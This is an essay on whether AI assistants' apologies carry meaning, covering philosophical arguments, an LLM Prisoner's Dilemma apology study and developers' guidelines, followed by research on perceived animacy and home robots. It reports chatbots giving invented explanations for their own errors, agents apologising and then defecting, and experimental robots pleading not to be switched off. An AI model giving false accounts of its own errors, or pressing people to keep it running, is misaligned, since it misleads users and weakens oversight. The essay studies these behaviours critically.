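The philosopher John Perry gave a well-known example of what first-person beliefs add. He followed a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He then stopped and fixed the bag. An assistant does something similar when it checks its records, finds that it made the booking and offers to exchange the ticket. If first-person beliefs are just beliefs that guide action in this way, some assistants may have them. But if they also require self-awareness,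 as Magnus and colleagues think, an assistant's behaviour can't settle whether it has them.

### Make-believe

People learn from chatbots even if chatbots can't assert anything. Fintan Mallory (2023) explains this as make-believe, using the philosopher Kendall Walton's distinction between caring about the imagined thing and caring about the real object used to imagine it. A child who pretends that the couch is a fire engine cares about the fire engine, and could use a bathtub instead. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there cares about the stars. The pretence helps the friend find the right spot, though neither of them has to believe there is a hunter in the sky.

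On Mallory's account, a chatbot's statements work like the constellation Orion. Users go along with the idea that someone has told them the museum closes at five, which gives them a claim about the museum that they can check. They can do this without noticing that they are pretending.

Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument but deny that it works for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to more pretence about the chatbot. They imagine a computer game character who apologises for forgetting the player's real birthday. The player can pretend that the character cares, but learns nothing about the world. They also doubt that people treat chatbots as game characters. People mostly use them to find things out, and the companion app Replika advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares".

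Clark and Fischer's theory that people play along with a depicted character could explain why a user answers an apology with "no worries". But the theory doesn't give the apology the value outside the fiction that Magnus and colleagues ask for.

However, they also describe how apologies could have that value. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and refused to apologise when it had made none, users could tell from its apologies whether it had made a mistake and how serious it was. The make-believe would then help users as Orion does. So this part of the argument depends on how chatbots behave, which can change with every new model. Copilot's apology for an unidentified error does not meet these conditions, but a later model's apologies might.

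### Promises and a change of heart

Magnus and colleagues' last argument concerns moral agency. Someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as accountable and able to make credible commitments, which helps to confirm the offender's change of heart. They say chatbots can't take part in this exchange because they have no intentions and can't make plans or sustain a relationship. Many don't retain the conversation after the user closes the window. Versions with memory may cost money, or users may have switched the memory off.

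This objection has weakened as more chatbots have gained memory. The assistant can save a note to show the full date before paying, then follow it in January. People rely on such aids too, and a man who forgets his sister's birthday makes his apology more credible by setting a yearly reminder on his phone. Magnus and colleagues would answer that better behaviour later doesn't show that the earlier apology expressed a decision to change. But it is also hard to establish that the brother's apology expressed such a decision, and his sister will probably judge it by whether he rings next year.

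If the company replaces the model in February and the new one reads the note and shows the date, it keeps a promise that a different model made. Governments honour treaties signed by their predecessors because the promise belongs to the state. Similarly, the assistant's promise makes most sense as the company's, since the company keeps the notes and decides whether the next model will read them.

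Magnus and colleagues also object that chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this might be showing deference, but their apologies would mean little. They ask whether chatbot apologies are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made with indifference to truth. Strictly they aren't, because an apology is sincere or insincere rather than true or false. But an apology does imply an account of who did what to whom, and a speaker can be indifferent to whether that account is accurate. This charge would be fair against Copilot, though a better system could avoid it without having feelings.

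### Information and courtesy

An apology without remorse can still be useful if it tells the woman what went wrong. But "Booking error: 11 December instead of 18 December" would be just as useful, so the value of the information is a stronger reason to admit the mistake than to say "sorry".

The word "sorry" may be worth keeping as a courtesy. Magnus and colleagues accept that bare apologies have some value as rituals of politeness. Shop staff say sorry when they have run out of milk, and customers don't suppose that they feel guilty. On this view nobody is deceived, and removing the word would only make the machine seem curt.

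The courtesy defence is much stronger for a short "sorry" than for Copilot's claim that the user's trust was important to it. It also depends on users knowing whether the words reflect any feeling or learning. Most people in the IBM study didn't think chatbots had emotions, but one person in Sen and Lee's experiment wrongly thought that the chatbot had learned from its mistake. A false belief about learning could do more damage than a false belief about guilt, because someone who thinks the fault has gone may stop checking.

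### Apologies between AI agents

The woman could judge whether the assistant's apology is worth anything if she knew how often better behaviour follows it. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with pairs of AI agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect and tries to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets none and its partner gets 10. Each agent therefore always does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

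The researchers told each agent how the previous round had gone, for example that it had defected while its partner cooperated. The agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. Each agent then saw what the other had sent and chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. The researchers ran 8,640 games with four models, always pairing a model with a copy of itself.

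GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. When they also had information about an earlier round, they apologised 95 and 97 percentage points more often for exploiting their partner than for being exploited. Their apologies therefore indicated when they were at fault, as Magnus and colleagues require, although the agents were given the facts and had no angry user insisting that they were wrong. The gap was only 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large 3 apologised slightly more often when its partner had exploited it.

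The table shows what happened after an agent exploited a cooperating partner and then apologised. The first two columns come from the experiment without compensation and the last two from the experiment with it.

| Model | Agent cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Paid compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
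| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Whether an apology predicts cooperation depends on the model. After Claude had exploited its partner, an apology was a good sign, because without one it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time. But after both agents had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised (49 per cent of the time) than if it didn't (94 per cent). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so reliably after defecting that there were almost no cases without an apology to compare, and their partners could have predicted cooperation without reading the message.

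Compensation seems to have mattered to the partners of Gemini agents. All eight that received points cooperated, compared with four of the 22 that received only words. The agents chose when to pay, so something else about those rounds may explain the difference. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a free drink satisfied people at least as well as a robot's apology. With Claude, the pattern was reversed. Both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 rounds after a payment and in 9 of 16 after words alone, though a difference that size could be chance.

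Some of the broken promises may have been misunderstandings. Option A meant defecting and option B cooperating, but some messages had them the wrong way round. After a round in which both agents had cooperated, one Claude agent wrote that they should try "cooperating with mutual OptionA". An agent that had the labels reversed would think it had just defected, apologise for that, and then defect while believing it was keeping its word. Ufeoshi and colleagues mention inaccurate descriptions as one possible cause and don't accuse the models of deceit. The agent's partner would find it hard to tell such a mistake from deceit.

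The game is limited evidence about assistants. The researchers assigned the offence, so the agents apologised for something they hadn't chosen to do. The game ended after the next move, and the compensation points had no effect on it, so the agents lost little by making the "costly" apologies. No people took part. The results do show that the same apology can mean quite different things when it comes from different models.

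### Explaining the error

The IBM study found that people liked explanatory apologies best overall, so it matters that the explanations are true. In November 2024 a user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. It said it couldn't supply them and apologised for the inconvenience. When the user asked why, it said that links might infringe copyright or look like an endorsement. The user objected that this made no sense, and the chatbot then said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give links. It admitted that it didn't know the reasons for the policy and shouldn't have mentioned copyright.

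The first explanation was evidently invented to fill a gap. The second sounds more plausible, but it came from the same source and the user had no better way of checking it. Google's Gemini gave an even odder explanation in October 2024, when a user asked why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man. The reply attributed the assumption to "a subconscious bias on my part". A thoughtful person might say that, but it is misleading from a system whose assumption probably came from its training text.

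Anthropic says in its published guidelines for its Claude models that Claude may be uncertain whether its reports about itself reflect what is happening inside it. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' game, the reasons the agents gave were a poor guide to what followed. After exploiting a partner, Claude and Mistral agents often said that they wanted to repair trust. Both agents then cooperated in about 74 per cent of those rounds when they ran on Claude and 23 per cent when they ran on Mistral. The stated reasons may still have been true, since an agent can want to repair trust and fail, but these results give little reason to rely on them.

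An assistant with memory and tools can look up its own records and report that it entered 11 December on the booking site. But if it says "I took 'next Friday' to mean this coming Friday", it is inferring the cause of the error, and the woman could make the same inference from the same records. An honest explanation would give the date as a fact and the cause as a guess. Researchers can test such guesses by planting the cause of an error, for example by slipping a wrong date into a document the assistant consults, and checking whether its explanation mentions the document.

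### What developers ask of their models

Some chatbots become more abject when users object to their manner. Eastwood (2026) complained in the Irish Times column *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone* that AI "just starts snivelling". An apology for apologising too much can have little to do with what the user wants. OpenAI has tried to make one persona less servile by instructing it to "feel no obligation to be subservient", a phrase that appears in the headline of TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*.

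In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and care about their consequences, as an ethically mature adult would, but without anxiety or "self-flagellation". This is partly because people who are afraid of failing often behave worse, and Anthropic thinks the same could be true of Claude. In the case of the wrong train ticket, this suggests admitting the mistake plainly and making a serious attempt to put it right, with no show of anguish.

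Anthropic thinks Claude may have emotions in a functional sense, meaning internal states that influence its behaviour as emotions would, and it doesn't want Claude to mask them. But it also wants Claude to follow the norms of professional settings, where people seldom share minor feelings, and it warns that claiming too much feeling could do harm. So a booking assistant would normally keep any embarrassment to itself. Training a model to sound calm after errors improves its replies if any distress it expresses is only a habit of wording. But if the distress reflects a state that affects what the model does next, the training also hides a warning about its behaviour.

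The guidelines also contain an apology. Anthropic says it isn't developing AI as an ideal actor in an ideal world would, and it apologises if Claude's interests matter morally and Anthropic is making things unnecessarily worse for it. Anthropic really doesn't know whether that condition holds, so the "if" is less evasive than it usually sounds in an apology. Smith imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it, and says this can mean a good deal to the person apologising. Magnus and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the dog can apologise back.

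OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. The new version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about what the model does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, care, includes following social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Admitting an error fits the first value, and a short "sorry" could fit the second.

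Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec also drops most of the old rules about style. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the deleted material included kindness and love of humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. OpenAI would therefore judge an apology mainly by whether the model told the user what it did, while Anthropic would also consider the attitude Claude takes to its mistake.

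Mowshowitz also criticises a change in how OpenAI classifies errors. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) listed execution errors, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, separately from misaligned goals. It suggested reducing the impact of execution errors by limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty. The new version puts both under failures that originate with the model, and Mowshowitz would have kept them apart. He is right where apologies are concerned. A user who gets the wrong dose because of a slip needs the correct figure and a reason to double-check. If the model was pursuing some goal of its own, the correct figure isn't enough, and no apology from that model should reassure anyone.

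He also notes that OpenAI lets users override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. A user could therefore ask an assistant not to report side effects, and might then never learn of an error that needed an apology.

### Who should say sorry

The shortest response to an error is a correction without comment. If the assistant writes only "Your train leaves at 9:14 on Friday 18 December", the answer is right, but the woman may not realise that she holds a useless ticket for the 11th. She needs to know what was wrong before she can claim a refund.

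A brief acknowledgement solves this. "I booked the 11th by mistake. Changing it costs £40. Shall I go ahead?" gives her the facts and the choice. Adding "sorry" takes only one word, and most people would find it polite. This is probably the best option for ordinary errors, especially since some people find longer apologies wordy or fake. The assistant should acknowledge an error only if there was one. If it checks its records and finds that it booked the right date, it should say so politely, even if the user is annoyed.

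A full apology adds regret, an admission of moral fault and a promise. The promise is worth making only if the software will keep it. Users cannot check the regret, and a longer expression of it is more likely to make them think that the system has learned a lesson. Magnus and colleagues go further and consider whether chatbots should avoid "I" altogether, which would prevent most apologies. But they accept that apologies might do more good than harm if they came to reflect whether there had been an error and how serious it was, as long as users knew that they were dealing with a machine.

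When an error costs someone money or causes worse harm, the apology should come from a company rather than the assistant. "That was my mistake" sounds like an acceptance of blame, but the assistant has no money to compensate anyone and can't answer a claim in court. Its apology can even draw attention away from the people who can do these things. Magnus and colleagues say that designers should make clear who or what is responsible for a failure, to comply with regulations and so that people trust the right things.

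Several parties could be responsible. OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, while developers direct the applications they build within those boundaries and users direct the work. If the model often misreads dates, its maker should answer for that. If the travel company let the model pay without asking for confirmation, the company is more seriously at fault, because a confirmation screen would have caught the error whatever the model did. The woman's "next Friday" was ambiguous, but people often speak that way, and a booking service should expect it.

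Companies can make empty apologies too. But a company can refund the ticket, change the software and still exist next year, so it can meet the demand for reform and redress better than the assistant can. It also has managers who can feel ashamed. The company has to know about the error first, and the woman may not bother to complain about £40, so the assistant should report the mistake to the company as well as to her.

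## How shape and movement make an object seem alive

People can see an object as alive even when it has no face or voice. In Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, people watched an animated film of triangles and a circle. *When shapes are more than shapes* recounts that viewers saw a fight when one triangle vibrated close to another.

Heider and Simmel made the film by hand and didn't control the movements closely, according to *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)*, so it couldn't show which details mattered. Later researchers built displays that changed one feature at a time. Three features that make a shape seem alive stand out in Brian Scholl and Patrice Tremoulet's 2000 review of these experiments: it starts moving without a push, it changes direction to reach a goal or avoid an obstacle, and it reacts to what other shapes do. *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building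 block for animacy perception* adds sudden changes of speed and a body that points the way it is going. Ordinary collisions can't easily explain most of these features. A ball that speeds up when nothing has touched it seems to have its own source of energy, as animals do.

A single moving shape can seem alive. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* describes an experiment in which Tremoulet and Feldman showed adults one object crossing an empty background. Changes in speed and direction did most to make it look alive, especially when its long axis stayed in line with its path. When other researchers made a single dot look increasingly self-propelled, people's ratings of how alive it seemed rose gradually. Designers can therefore adjust how alive an object seems by degrees.

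The impression that an object is alive forms quickly and is hard to resist. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, suggests that it comes from specialised visual processes that evolved to detect living things. *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* reports that newborn babies and newly hatched chicks also respond to self-propelled shapes. Seeing life too readily was probably an advantage, since a chick loses little by mistaking a leaf for a hawk but could die if it mistakes a hawk for a leaf. This supports Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation for quick reactions, but seeing something as alive is very different from being polite to it.

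### A lamp that turns toward the speaker

If someone knocks a desk lamp and its head swings round, it behaves like any other object. A motor could sweep the head from side to side at a constant speed without a push, but a fan does that too, and few people think a fan is alive. If the head speeds up, stops halfway and turns back, someone watching may wonder what the lamp is doing, or whether it is broken.

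A goal makes the same movements easier to understand. If the head moves across the table, stops when its light falls on the woman's notebook, and tilts to get round a vase that blocks the beam, it seems to be trying to light the notebook. If it turns to the woman when she speaks and to her friend when he answers, it seems to be listening.

Two microphones and a motor could produce this last effect without any understanding of speech. To test whether the lamp's reactions matter or only its extra movement, a researcher could record its turns and replay them to another pair of people, out of step with their conversation. The second pair would see the same movements, but the lamp would not be reacting to them. If they found it just as alive, the timing of its turns wouldn't matter.

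Most of the evidence for these steps comes from shapes on screens, which viewers can interpret only by how they move, whereas people already recognise an object such as a lamp. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Erel and colleagues with a physical robot, a small ball that rolled in a dome. The researchers asked people only to sort its movements into forward and backward. People still associated the movements with the robot's willingness to interact, even when this made the sorting harder.

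### Shape, movement and speech

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish the human features that designers give a robot from the human qualities that people attribute to it. Researchers often use "anthropomorphism" for both. Few people think a shop mannequin has feelings, even though it has a very human shape. A lamp can seem curious when its only human feature is a "neck". Phillips and de Visser also note that people can interpret the same movement differently. If a robot backs away when someone approaches, one observer may think it is frightened and another that it is politely making room.

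Speech is another cue. *Wait for It* (2026) compares ways of filling the delay while a virtual-reality character prepares its answer. Eighteen people gave the character an average animacy rating of 4.22 when it made thinking gestures, 3.67 when it did nothing, 3.44 when it used spoken fillers and 3.39 when a spinner appeared. Gestures were clearly better than fillers and the spinner, but their advantage over doing nothing could be chance (p = 0.056). Non-speech sounds may not help much either, since *Sound effects have only minor contribution to perceptions of anthropomorphism and animacy* reports that they added little to how human or alive simple animated shapes seemed.

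Once an object seems alive, people also interpret its stillness. *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation* (2026) describes CHORA, a fluffy robot with a simulated heartbeat and breathing that people feel by touch. Of 30 participants, 22 described it as a comforting presence or a companion. Eight interpreted its movement as vitality and its stillness as illness, tiredness or death. A designer who adds breathing to an object therefore also has to consider how people will interpret it when the breathing stops.

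### Measuring animacy

Researchers usually measure animacy with the Godspeed questionnaire, in which people rate a robot between pairs of opposite words. It has 24 pairs in five groups, covering anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. *Humans vs. Robots* gives "dead–alive" and "fake–natural" as examples and reports that answers within each group usually agree well with one another. This consistency doesn't show that the animacy questions measure only animacy.

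Questions about how alive a robot seems overlap heavily with questions about anthropomorphism. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that ratings on the two scales were so closely correlated that a single scale would have been simpler. Phillips and de Visser add that the anthropomorphism scale mixes questions about how human a robot looks with questions about what people attribute to it. A study that reports higher scores on both scales may therefore have found only one effect.

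People also fill in the questionnaire after the encounter, but the impression that something is alive arises almost at once. By the time they answer, they may have reminded themselves that it was a machine. It is unclear what someone means by rating a lamp 3 out of 5 between dead and alive. Clark and Fischer's objection that people interpret such questions metaphorically applies here too.

### The uncanny valley

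A more lifelike robot isn't always more likeable. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to artificial figures as they become more human, but feel uneasy when the figures are almost human. He thought affection would recover only when a figure was very close to a real person. The idea is known as the uncanny valley because the drop in affection looks like a valley on a graph. Mori also suggested that movement would change the effect.

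The evidence for the uncanny valley as a general rule is inconsistent, though most people who have seen a poor wax figure or a stiff digital face will recognise the unease. In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) compared several versions of the hypothesis and found support for one in which the unease comes from a mismatch between features, such as realistic skin and artificial eyes. This is narrower than Mori's claim, because a figure could be almost human without any mismatch. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites studies in which blended images close to the human end produced positive reactions, where Mori's curve predicts negative ones.

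Two problems of method make the results hard to compare. Mori's word for the feeling, *shinwakan*, is difficult to translate, and researchers have measured familiarity, likeability, affinity and eeriness. Many have also chosen a few near-human figures without defining what makes them near-human or eerie. Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016) warn in *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley* that this can make the argument circular. If researchers choose androids because they are creepy, they learn little about human likeness by showing that people find them creepy.

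*Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* offers a simpler explanation, in which distortions make any face stranger but people notice them far more in a realistic one. A cartoon character can have enormous eyes, while a nearly human android looks wrong if its eyes are slightly too far apart. On this account, a lamp can take many shapes without looking strange. But a mismatch, such as lively movements with a flat voice, could still bother people.

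### Reluctance to switch off a robot

Ratings don't show whether animacy changes what people do, so some researchers have asked people to switch a robot off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a moving face. The robot gave some players intelligent suggestions and others stupid ones. It was also agreeable with some players, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, while with others it insisted on its turn. Participants knew beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

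Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot, 17.7 seconds for the stupid, agreeable one, 15.3 seconds for the intelligent, disagreeable one, and 11.8 seconds for the stupid, disagreeable one. Every participant eventually switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw the intelligent robot as more alive, but they advised great care because only 38 people were left in the analysis, with 8 to 11 in each group. Times also varied widely among people who had the intelligent, agreeable robot.

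A slow participant may have felt sorry for the robot, or may have been listening to it. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) told participants to hit a humanoid robot on the head, stopped them before they did, and interviewed 65 of them about their hesitation. Some had seen the robot as a social being, but others had been thinking about the cost of breaking it, doubted that the mallet was real, or needed time to take in the instruction. Riddoch and Cross also note that Bartneck's group hadn't asked people whether the robot seemed alive, and that the group later acknowledged it had only assumed this.

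Leaving the robot on is a clearer sign of reluctance. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …*, had 85 people, mostly students, plan a week and play a question-and-answer game with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid the light would never come back. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot said nothing. Those who switched it off took 10.0 seconds when it objected and 4.7 when it didn't.

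Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to go against its will. Three just said they had a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues also varied the conversation, so that the robot either joked and talked about its birthday or only recorded answers. They expected people to be more reluctant to switch off the sociable robot, but the style of conversation made no significant difference to how many left it on. People hesitated longer when the businesslike robot objected (14.4 seconds) than when the sociable one did (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's sudden show of emotion surprised people, which again suggests that hesitation reflects more than sympathy.

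The closest thing to a repeat supports the finding about pleas. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 people to switch off a Nao robot at the end of a task. The robot then asked them not to because it was afraid of the dark, and 35 of them (33 per cent) left it on. This is close to the 30 per cent in the 2018 study, although leaving the robot on here meant disobeying an instruction. Every robot pleaded, so the study can't show how many people would have left on a robot that didn't plead. Whether people had worked as the robot's equal or its supervisor made no difference to how many left it on.

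It is harder to explain why everyone switched off the begging iCat, even though they believed this would erase its personality. Bartneck's participants got the order by walkie-talkie when it was time to switch the robot off, while Őrsi's got it before the task, and a fresh order may have been harder to ignore. The studies also used different robots. Other results in the field have failed to replicate. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, describe several failed attempts to reproduce established findings on social facilitation, the effect of another's presence on how well people do a task.

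All three switching-off experiments tested what a robot said or how it behaved in conversation, and none compared ways of moving. Oberlender and Erel varied the movement, but only after people had pressed the button to switch the robot off. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned and nodded as if interested. The students then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm folded slowly inward before the motors stopped.

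Seventeen of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold slowly did so, and most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. "Dead" is also an ordinary word for a machine with no power, so some of the first group may not have been treating the arm as a creature. But one described it as "helpless", a word people seldom use for a machine that has lost power.

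After switching the arm off, people rated it on a scale from dead to alive. They rated it as more animate after the slow fold (3.09 out of 5) than after the collapse (2.68). But someone who thought the arm had just died could give it a low score because it had seemed alive a minute earlier, so the strongest impressions of life may have produced low scores.

### Apple's expressive lamp

In *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) at Apple designed a robot desk lamp whose movements are meant to convey intention, attention, attitude and emotion as well as complete a task. For example, the lamp can look at a book before moving toward it, or lower its head to suggest sadness. It has an arm with six joints and a head containing a light, a projector and a camera. The idea came partly from *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's short film about two desk lamps.

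Hu and colleagues express this as a choice among paths, where a path (τ) is the series of positions and situations that the lamp goes through. The lamp should choose actions that give the highest value of

F(τ) + γE(τ)

F is the functional score, which gives one point for each time step the lamp spends at its goal, so a quicker route scores higher. E is the expressive score, which adds up how well each moment on the path communicates something to the user. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much expression counts, and can vary with the task and the person.

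Suppose the lamp has ten time steps in which to light a book. If it takes the direct route, it arrives at step five and scores 6 for function and, say, 1 for expression. If it looks at the reader first, it arrives at step seven and scores 4 for function and 5 for expression. With expression weighted by γ, the totals are 6 + γ and 4 + 5γ, so the lamp goes straight to the book when γ is zero and looks at the reader first when γ is above 0.5.

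The formula is a way of thinking about the design. It did not produce the movements, which animators and researchers designed by hand and recorded in advance. To use it, someone would have to supply the expressive scores, which is the hard part. E also adds up a score for each moment separately, so the total is the same whether the lamp looks at the reader before or after lighting the book. But a look signals an intention only if it comes first, so a working version would have to score sequences of movement as well as single moments.

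In the user study, 21 people at Apple watched videos of a person using the lamp for six tasks, three of which Hu and colleagues classed as functional and three as social. Each task had a plain and an expressive version.

| Task | Plain version | What the expressive version added |
|---|---|---|
| Photography light (functional) | Moves the light where the user points | Leans toward the object, looks back at the user |
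| Projected instructions (functional) | Moves into place and projects a video | Looks at what the user is doing |
| Request it can't carry out (functional) | Reaches as far as it can, reports the error | Hesitates, stretches, shakes its head |
| Water reminder (social) | Lights up the cup, gives a spoken reminder | Pushes the cup toward the user, looks at them |
| Conversation (social) | Only talks | Looks, points, dances, hangs its head |
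| Music (social) | Plays music without moving | Dances in time |

After each video, participants rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on human-likeness, intelligence, character, engagement, sense of connection and willingness to interact. The expressive lamp averaged 56.16 and the plain one 28.77. In the three social tasks, the expressive lamp scored significantly higher on all six measures. In the functional tasks, the lamps did not differ significantly in perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

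The average gap is large, but the published test overstates how certain it is. Its statistic (t = 19.85) is about what one gets by treating all 756 ratings of each version as independent, although they came from only 21 people. The difference between social and functional tasks is also hard to interpret. In two of the three social tasks the plain lamp didn't move at all, so people were comparing movement with stillness. In the functional tasks both versions moved, and people interpreted even the plain movements. One said that the plain lamp "seemed to struggle" as it stretched toward a note it couldn't reach.

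Participants' comments are a better guide to when expression helps. Several compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child, and one found the plain lamp "kinda creepy" in conversation because it seemed to stare. During photography, however, some wanted the light to hold still. One thought the stretching and hesitation would be fine the first time but would soon make people impatient. Others complained of a mismatch, as recent accounts of the uncanny valley would predict. They found the lamp's voice too stiff for its friendly movements, and one viewer, who thought the lamp had no camera, felt it was fake for it to "look" at notes. Older participants liked the expressive lamp less, though the oldest was only 51.

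Hu and colleagues did not ask participants whether the lamp seemed alive, and participants saw it only on video, which may exaggerate such effects. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behaviour and the way researchers described it influenced how much of a mind people saw in it in a virtual setting, but not in the real world.

Some methods generate expressive movement automatically. *ExpressMM* (2026), a paper on expressive behaviour for a mobile robot arm, describes systems that learn it from demonstrations. With one system, people identified the intended emotions more often than chance, though that is a low standard. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a stricter test, in which participants watch a robot arm designed to look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful and describe its state in their own words before they see any list of options. People who have to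 choose from a list can pick the nearest word even if the movement conveyed nothing to them.

Whether a robot expresses an emotion may matter more than whether people can identify it. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026), people recognised only some of the emotions that Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, was meant to express. Its movements affected how warm and sociable they thought it was even when they hadn't identified the emotion.

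## Whether assistants should look and move like robots or stay plain objects

The cook's smart speaker sits on a shelf and never moves. A company could put the same software into a lamp that turns its head, a boxy machine that tidies the kitchen, or a humanoid with silicone skin. In 2026 companies were taking orders for robotic lamps and humanoids, and a start-up had unveiled a boxy robot.

### From speakers to humanoids

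Several of the newest home robots are lamps. Mori, from the start-up OKA, is a 26-centimetre table lamp with a domed head that lifts to show cartoonish eyes, according to Eberhardt (2026), *Mori AI robot "resembles a contemporary table lamp"*. It turns toward people who enter the room and sways to music, and its owner mostly controls it by touch. *Discover Mori* (AndroidGuys, 2026) reports that OKA is taking preorders at $799. A desk robot called Lamp watches its owner's posture, remembers strangers' faces and answers emails, according to the headline of Coggan (2026), *Meet Lamp*. Lume is a $2,699 floor lamp that folds laundry and makes beds. Its maker, Syncere, says it has reached customers' homes, but *Robot lamp maker Syncere raises $11M pre-seed led by a16z Speedrun* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first deliveries as still to come.

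Voxel clearly looks like a robot. It is as tall as a kitchen counter, with a body of coloured plastic boxes, LED eyes and simple grippers (Eberhardt's *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel*, 2026). It waters plants and sweeps up crumbs. Eno, a multi-purpose robot from Genesis AI, also avoids the human form (Bell's *Not human, but helpful*, 2026). In Japan, pet-like robots such as Sony's Aibo and Casio's Moflin offer more comfort than help (The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort*, 2026).

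UBTech's U1 is the most human-looking of these machines. It comes in a 183-centimetre male and a 168-centimetre female version, with silicone skin and 88 motorised joints, and it can hold a conversation and keep eye contact. Prices range from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan, or about $17,600 to $145,000 (Chang's *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, 2026). UBTech reported more than 11,000 orders by the end of June and planned to ship the first robots on 16 September (TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1*, 2026). Realbotix sells the top half of a humanoid, without arms, for under $12,000 (Thompson's *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, 2026).

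These products are too new to show whether people will keep using them, but an earlier home robot called Jibo has already been launched and discontinued. It had a swivelling body and a round screen with a single glowing dot for an eye. It was crowdfunded in 2014 and went on sale in 2017 for $899. *Time* magazine named it one of that year's best inventions, as it did Lume in 2026. By 2017, Amazon and Google were selling speakers that did more for a fraction of the price. Jibo's company sold its assets in 2018, and the next year the robots began announcing that their servers would soon shut down, which would disable most of their functions.

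### Doing more and looking alive

Designers were already arguing about this in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences and published the debate as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted people to work on visible objects such as sliders and icons, see the effect at once and be able to undo it, so that they would understand the machine and stay responsible for what it did. Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that computers had become too complicated for people to do everything by hand. She wanted software agents that learn a user's habits and take over some of the work.

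Maes didn't argue that agents should look like people. An agent that sorts email in the background needs no face. How much a machine does by itself and how alive it looks are separate choices, though products often combine them. A heating timer runs by itself and looks like a box, whereas Jibo looked lively but could do very little.

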